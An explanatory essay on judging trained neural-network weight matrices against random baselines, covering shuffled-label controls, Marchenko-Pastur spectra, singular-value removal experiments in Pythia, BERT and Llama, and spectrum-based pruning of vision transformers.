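Comparing trained weights with their initial values shows what changed in a particular training run, but the size of the change is hard to interpret. Conjecture measured the distance between the current and initial weights of the Pythia models. For the feed-forward layers, it rose quickly, peaked between the 20th and 40th saved versions, and then levelled off or declined. Weight decay alone can produce such a distance. If it halves every entry of a matrix, the matrix moves by half its original norm. The correlation between initial and current entries distinguishes this shrinkage from changes in the entries' relative values, since it stays at 1 when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

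Training a second network on shuffled labels controls for more of the training process. The inputs, the network's design and the optimizer stay the same, but the labels are no longer related to the inputs. Structure that appears in both networks doesn't depend on the real task. It may come from the optimizer or from the main patterns of variation in the inputs. Park and colleagues found that these patterns could produce structure even when training went badly. For a language model, which predicts the next word, a researcher could shuffle the words of the training text.

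A network trained on shuffled labels still learns, because a large enough network can memorize random labels one by one. Memorizing may also take more steps and move the weights further than learning a real rule would. The spectrum of the shuffled-label network could then differ more from that of a Gaussian matrix than the spectrum of a network trained on the real labels does, so a researcher should compare the two networks after the same number of steps as well as at the same training error.

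A second run on the real task shows whether a result recurs. Conjecture compared two Pythia models, one trained on the full data and the other on the same data without duplicate documents. The histograms and the growth of the weights looked very similar in both, although at one model size the attention weights changed more abruptly in the model trained without duplicates. Two untrained networks with the same design would also have similar histograms, so agreement between the learned directions, which Park and colleagues measured, would be stronger evidence that a result recurs.

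By training a network many times, a researcher can describe the whole distribution of trained matrices. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, trained the same small digit classifier 1,000 times from Gaussian starting weights and 1,000 times from uniform ones. The classifier had three hidden layers of 10 units each and was about 90 percent accurate. They asked whether the trained weights could still be Gaussian but correlated.

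An unrestricted Gaussian model of a 10 by 10 matrix has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. Hirst and Ramgoolam reduced these to 13 parameters by requiring the model to stay the same when the rows and columns are reordered in the same way. Two parameters describe the means, and the other 11 describe the variances and covariances, including covariances between entries in the same row or column. Independent Gaussian entries are the special case in which six parameters are zero and the other seven are equal.

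They fitted a 13-parameter model to averages of single entries and of products of two entries, then used it to predict 39 averages of products of three and four entries. A model with independent Gaussian entries described the matrices well before training but poorly afterwards. The 13-parameter model described them well throughout training, for both kinds of starting weights and at every depth they tested. In wider layers, however, they found specific departures from the 13-parameter model.

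This baseline can show whether a departure goes beyond shifted means and correlations between pairs of entries, but it requires hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. It also assumes, partly for convenience, a symmetry under reordering rows and columns together. This pairs each input unit with an output unit, although the units in neighbouring layers have no natural pairing. A model that allowed rows and columns to be reordered separately would have only five parameters.

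### Randomizing a whole network

Replacing every weight matrix tests the network's activity instead of the weights themselves. Each random matrix usually has the same norm as the trained one, which amounts to matching the variance of every layer. In a copy of GPT-2 Large randomized this way, the vectors for most pairs of words in a text point in nearly the same direction by about the fifth layer, with cosines above 0.9. In the trained model, they are much further apart.

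The control shows that the network's design and the size of its weights are not enough to keep the vectors apart, so some other property of the trained weights must do so, but it doesn't identify which one. Giving each random matrix the singular values of its trained counterpart would show whether the spectra are enough, and giving it the trained row and column scales would show whether those are enough. The control also can't show which layer the effect comes from, because a small difference in an early layer can grow as the signal passes through later ones. Randomizing one layer at a time would help locate the source.

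A random network also lacks everything that training produces, including effects that don't depend on meaningful text. If the vectors were also separated in a copy trained on shuffled words, the separation would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about word order.

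## From a statistical departure to a claim about function

Comparing a trained matrix with any random baseline can't show whether the network uses the components that depart from it. That evidence has to come from the layer's inputs, the network's behaviour or further training runs. If a component's singular vector matches a direction in which the inputs vary, the data probably shaped it. If removing the component makes the network worse, the network depends on it. If the component reappears after retraining from a different random start, it isn't specific to one run.

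### Departures at both ends of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues examined layer inputs and the effects of removing singular values in BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the inputs, F, whose eigenvectors are the main directions in which the inputs vary, and compared these directions with the right singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix. In the removal experiments, they sorted each matrix's singular values by size, split them into tenths, and set one tenth to zero in all matrices of the same type. The table shows the results for Pythia, with damage measured as the rise in perplexity on text from books.

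| Matrices | Singular values outside the random range | Overlap with input directions | Damage from removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Large ones | At the large end | Greatest for the largest values, then declining |
| Attention output | Almost none | Little or none in most blocks | Mostly limited to the largest values |
| Feed-forward | Large and small ones | At both ends | Greatest for the largest values, but the smallest matter more than the middle ones |

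Staats and colleagues report in their published abstract that removing values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

The pattern has exceptions. In block 15 of Pythia, the attention output matrix overlapped with the inputs at the large end, and one feed-forward matrix had no overlap at the small end. In Llama, the feed-forward matrix that writes to the running sum showed little overlap at the small end, though the two that read from it overlapped there.

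These results are a reason not to treat small singular values as noise. In a thin matrix, even the smallest singular values need not be close to zero. The feed-forward matrices of BERT and Pythia are four times as long as they are wide, so c is 0.25 and the random bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in units of s√n. A singular value at the lower edge is a third as large as one at the upper edge. In a square matrix, the bulk reaches down to zero and leaves no room for outliers below it. Staats and colleagues argue that training can use a thin matrix's small singular values to weaken some directions relative to the others.

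### Why size alone is a poor guide

The effect of a component on a layer's output depends on its singular value and on the inputs. Removing the component with singular value σᵢ and input direction vᵢ changes the output by an average squared length of

$$\sigma_i^2\; v_i^{T} F\, v_i,$$

if the inputs have mean zero. The second factor is the variance of the inputs along vᵢ. In a matrix with c = 0.25, a component at the lower edge therefore contributes as much to the output as one at the upper edge if the inputs vary nine times as much along its direction.

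A researcher who ranks components by singular value alone assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions, which they rarely do. The formula corrects for this but covers only the layer's output. Later layers may suppress a large change or amplify a small one, so the researcher still needs to measure the effect on the whole network.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

As with composition scores, the typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 between a singular vector and another direction is then 6.4 standard deviations from zero. Yet only 1 percent of the singular vector's squared length lies along that direction, because this share equals the squared cosine.

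Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with every eigenvector of F and kept the best match. Selecting the best match raises the similarity expected by chance.

| | d = 768 | d = 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine of one random pair | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Typical best match among d random perpendicular directions | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| z-score of a cosine of 0.1 for one pair | 2.8 | 6.4 |

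In BERT, where d is 768, a best match of 0.1 would be slightly below the chance level, although the same cosine for a single pair chosen in advance would be significant at the 1 percent level. Staats and colleagues found overlaps above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum of one BERT matrix. These overlaps are large as well as significant, since a cosine of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the singular vector's squared length, compared with about 1.5 percent for a typical random best match.

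The best match doesn't show which input direction a singular vector matches. A singular vector could match an eigenvector along which the inputs hardly vary, and removing that component would then hardly change the layer's output. Also reporting the input variance along each singular vector would show whether the matched direction matters.

### Inputs that fill few dimensions

Random directions are a reasonable baseline for a matrix that has never been trained on the data. But every training update to the weights depends on the inputs, so even random errors push the right singular vectors towards directions that are already prominent in the inputs.

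The effect is strongest when the inputs vary mostly in a few directions. If x and y are two independent inputs with mean zero and covariance F, the average of (x·y)² divided by the squared average length is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,F)^2},$$

which is one divided by the participation ratio of F's eigenvalues. The typical cosine is roughly the square root of this. For inputs with 4,096 entries and a participation ratio of 100, it is 0.1. The cosine that was 6.4 standard deviations from zero for random directions is thus an ordinary value for two unrelated inputs.

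The best match can be much higher. Suppose a single direction holds a quarter of the inputs' variance. If a singular vector were just one of the inputs scaled to length one, its cosine with that direction would typically be about 0.5. An overlap of 0.5 can therefore show that the data affected the weights without showing that the network learned anything useful from the data. A network trained on shuffled labels would be a better baseline here than random directions.

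The timing of the overlaps in Pythia helps separate these explanations. Staats and colleagues found no overlap in block 10 at the start of training. After 1,000 updates, the directions with the largest singular values overlapped with the inputs in every type of matrix, including the attention output matrix, which later lost most of its overlap. Random errors could have produced much of this early overlap. The directions with the smallest singular values overlapped with the inputs only later in training. Random errors are a less likely cause there, because adding noise along the directions in which the inputs vary most should make the matrix stretch them more, not less. Overlaps among the smallest singular values are therefore better evidence of learning than many of those among the largest, even though most researchers look for learned structure only among the largest.

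### Unstable singular vectors

If two singular values are equal, the matrix stretches every input direction in the plane of their singular vectors by the same factor. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane are then equally valid singular vectors, so the pair that software returns is arbitrary.

When the values are merely close, a small change to the weights can turn the vectors a long way. For a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with two eigenvalues on the diagonal, a gap g between them, and both off-diagonal zeros changed to e, the eigenvectors turn by an angle θ given by

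$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{g}.$$

In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1.0 and 1.1, changing the zeros to 0.1 turns the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the eigenvalues were 1.0 and 2.0, the same change would turn them by only 6 degrees.

This problem gets worse as matrices grow. The bulk of a square random matrix is 2s√n wide and contains n singular values, so the average gap between them is 2s/√n, which falls from 0.25s at n = 64 to 0.03s at n = 4,096. Independent noise in the entries mixes two singular vectors more when their singular values are closer together, and for a given gap and noise size, the amount of mixing doesn't depend on n. Noise a tenth as large as the weights would leave most bulk vectors of a 64 by 64 matrix recognisable, but it would mix each bulk vector of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with dozens of neighbours. The singular vectors of an outlier at 3.3, well clear of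 the bulk, would turn by only about 2 degrees at either size.

Researchers sometimes interpret a singular vector of a language model by comparing it with the vectors that represent words and listing the closest matches. A list of related words doesn't by itself show that the direction stands for a concept. Related words tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction that happens to lie close to one of them may lie close to several. Researchers should make the same lists for random directions and have someone judge both sets without knowing which is which. When several singular vectors have nearly equal singular values, it also helps to rotate them randomly within the space they span. If the rotated vectors give equally coherent lists, the original vectors weren't special, although the space might be.

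The instability also affects how we should interpret the low overlaps that Staats and colleagues found inside the bulk. A learned direction whose spike is below the detection threshold is spread thinly over many bulk vectors, so none of them matches it well. A layer that had learned directions both above and below the threshold would therefore still show high overlap outside the bulk and low overlap inside it.

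Measuring the overlap with a group of singular vectors reduces this problem. The squared cosines between an input direction and k singular vectors add up to the share of that direction's squared length that lies in their span. For random directions, this share averages k/d. With a tenth of the singular vectors in 768 dimensions, the average is 10 percent and the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. A group that contains 20 percent of an important input direction is therefore clear evidence of more overlap than chance, even if no single vector in the group stands out.

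### What a removal experiment measures

Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time also avoids most of the instability, because the result depends on the space the removed vectors span, not on the individual vectors. Only vectors near the boundary between two groups are ambiguous.

Choosing a control is harder. Staats and colleagues compared the groups with one another, so each removal affected the same number of directions but not the same amount of weight. In a random matrix with c = 0.25, the largest tenth of the singular values contains about 20 percent of the total squared weight and the smallest tenth only about 3 percent, and the difference is greater in a trained matrix with large outliers. Removing the largest values would therefore do more damage even if all directions were equally useful per unit of weight. The imbalance makes the result for the small values more convincing, because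 removing the smallest tenth of the feed-forward spectrum did more damage than removing a middle tenth that contained more weight.

A researcher could control for the amount of weight removed by removing randomly chosen components until their squared singular values add up to the same total as those of the tested components. A stricter control would match the change in the layer's output, using the formula above. If removing the tested components still did more damage, neither their size nor how often the inputs use them would explain it, so the reason would have to be what they contribute to the network.

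To test whether a singular value's departure from the random range matters, a researcher could reset it to a typical bulk value. If training reduced the value from 0.8 to 0.4 and performance falls after the reset, the network depends on that reduction. Setting the value to zero doesn't test this because it reduces the value further, so any drop in performance shows that the network depends on what was left of the component.

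### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, to try to explain why other researchers disagreed about small singular values. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and removed one tenth of the spectrum either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but removing them afterward reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the largest values after fine-tuning reduced accuracy to near chance. According to the published abstract, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

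An early draft of the paper concluded that small singular values matter mainly once a model has been fine-tuned. The experiment doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning can repair damage. A model that loses a tenth of its directions and then trains further can learn to perform the same functions with the rest. The final accuracy shows that the removed directions were replaceable, but the model may still have used them before. The Pythia results also count against the conclusion, since removing the smallest feed-forward singular values raised perplexity without any fine-tuning. A direct test would measure accuracy immediately after removal, to show the damage, and again after fine-tuning, to show how much of it training can repair.

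The same caution applies when removal improves a model. *Compress to Impress* (2025) describes LASER, a method by Sharma and colleagues that removes the components with smaller singular values from chosen matrices and can raise accuracy on a task without further training. LASER has to test each matrix in every layer to find where removal helps. The best of many attempts will look good partly by chance, so its gain has to be confirmed on examples not used in the search. Even a confirmed gain from removal in a few selected matrices doesn't show that small singular values are noise in general.

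*Compress to Impress* avoids the search by computing the gradient of the error with respect to each singular value. It uses only 100 examples to find the matrices that matter most for the task. The gradient shows whether slightly reducing a singular value would raise or lower the error, so unlike the Marchenko-Pastur edge, it measures function directly. But it describes only the effect of small changes, so it may not predict what happens after setting a large singular value to zero.

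Staats and colleagues suggest that LASER's gains may come from undoing alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, because alignment can reduce performance on some tasks. They warn that pruning an aligned model could erase the effects of this training. The warning is reasonable, but their fine-tuning experiment is at most indirect evidence for it, because answering BoolQ questions is a different skill from following instructions or avoiding harmful answers.

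### Random weights that a network needs

A component can also matter without having been learned. Staats and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one of them in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move during training. The ordinary network reached 53 percent accuracy on new images and the lazy one 44 percent. Removing the smallest 20 percent of the singular values from the three layers with 512 singular values hardly affected the ordinary network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's.

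They then trained a network with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. It reached 46 percent accuracy, compared with 53.5 percent for a fully trained copy. Next, they set singular values in the first two layers of both networks to zero until they had removed 80 percent of their total. The fully trained network still reached 50 percent, while the network with frozen layers fell to the level of random guessing.

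The frozen layers contained no learned structure and would have shown no departure from their own random baseline in any correct test, but the rest of the network had adapted to their exact outputs. Damage from removal is therefore evidence of function but not of learning. The experiment also contradicts the assumption that whatever looks random is safe to remove. In these networks, the parts that looked random were safer to remove when training had changed the layer a lot.

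### Pruning with the Marchenko-Pastur edge

If the singular values below the edge were all noise, removing them should leave a network's accuracy unchanged. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, tried removing them from vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images. They expected these values to be mostly noise, but removing the small ones significantly degraded performance, so they dropped this step.

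Their final method instead deletes small individual weights and trims small entries of the singular vectors. It uses the Marchenko-Pastur law to decide how much to remove from each layer. One measure is γ, the share of singular values below the fitted edge, which averaged 88.55 percent in the smaller of their two main models. The other is μ, the error of the fit, which averaged 0.3 but ranged from 1 percent in some layers to over 50 percent in others. In pruning cycle t, the share of the remaining weights to delete is proportional to

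$$[(1-\mu)\gamma]^{1.5/t}.$$

At equal γ, the share a layer loses in the first cycle is 2.8 times as large with a fit error of 1 percent as with a fit error of 50 percent. By the tenth cycle, the difference is only 11 percent. The random-matrix part of the method therefore mostly affects the early cycles.

Accuracy here is the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which the model's first guess is correct.

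| Model | Weights removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 86.5 million weights | about 30% | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 (1 epoch) |
| ViT-Large, about 300 million weights | 30% | 85.85 | 85.05 | 85.85 (1 epoch) |
| ViT-Large | 50% | 85.85 | | 84.48 (12 epochs) |

The figures without fine-tuning are the better test of function, because Berlyand and colleagues used no training data during pruning. On that test, removing these weights lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. For ViT-Large, one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training images) restored all the lost accuracy, so someone who saw only the final accuracy would think the deleted weights had done nothing.

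The small loss is also weak evidence that the deleted weights were noise. In a matrix of Gaussian entries, the smallest 30 percent contain only 1.5 percent of the total squared weight, so deleting them would change the matrix very little, whether or not it contained learned structure. Deleting a random 30 percent would be an unfairly harsh control because it would remove about 30 percent of the squared weight. A better-matched control would delete a random 1.5 percent, which would remove about as much squared weight as deleting the smallest 30 percent. To test whether the Marchenko-Pastur law helps, a researcher would also need to delete the smallest weights without using γ and μ to divide the cuts between layers.

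Berlyand and colleagues compared their results with those of four other pruning methods. On the image model DeiT-Base, without fine-tuning, their method lost 0.38 percentage points of accuracy for a 21 percent saving in computation, while the best competitor lost 0.91 points for a 22 percent saving. With fine-tuning and savings above 40 percent, their method lost 1.24 points and the best competitor lost 0.69, although that competitor was fine-tuned for much longer. These comparisons show that the method is competitive, but not how much of its success comes from random matrix theory, because the competing methods differ in many other ways.

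Their theory has a similar limit. They prove that removing the random part of a layer leaves accuracy almost unchanged in large networks, but the proof assumes that the layer consists of a few strong learned components plus independent noise. The failed attempt to remove small singular values suggests that real vision transformers don't meet this assumption.

A removal test may also be too coarse to locate the edge. Nishikawa and colleagues fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law to a small image network, LeNet, in two ways, and for each fit deleted the singular values below the resulting threshold in every layer. In the first fully connected layer, one fit kept 138 of the 500 singular values and the other kept 117. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3 percent with both fits, so the test gave no reason to classify the 21 components that only one fit kept as signal or noise.

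### Recurrence across training runs

Staats and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with five seeds, but each pretrained model comes from a single run. In all three model families, query matrices depart further from the random prediction than attention output matrices do. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but it could reflect where these matrices sit in the architecture, and it doesn't show that different runs learn the same directions.

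Comparing singular vectors between runs is difficult because two networks can represent the same information along different internal directions. Researchers can instead give both networks the same text and record each component's activation on every word, calculated as the dot product of its right singular vector with the layer's input. If two components do the same job, their activations should rise and fall together. For unrelated components and 1,000 independent words, the typical correlation would be about 0.03. Chance correlations are higher in real text because neighbouring words are related and both networks respond to the same main patterns. A stronger test is to remove the matching component from each network. If both networks then make errors on the same kinds of sentence, and removing other components that affect the output by the same amount doesn't cause those errors, the component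 probably has the same function in both.
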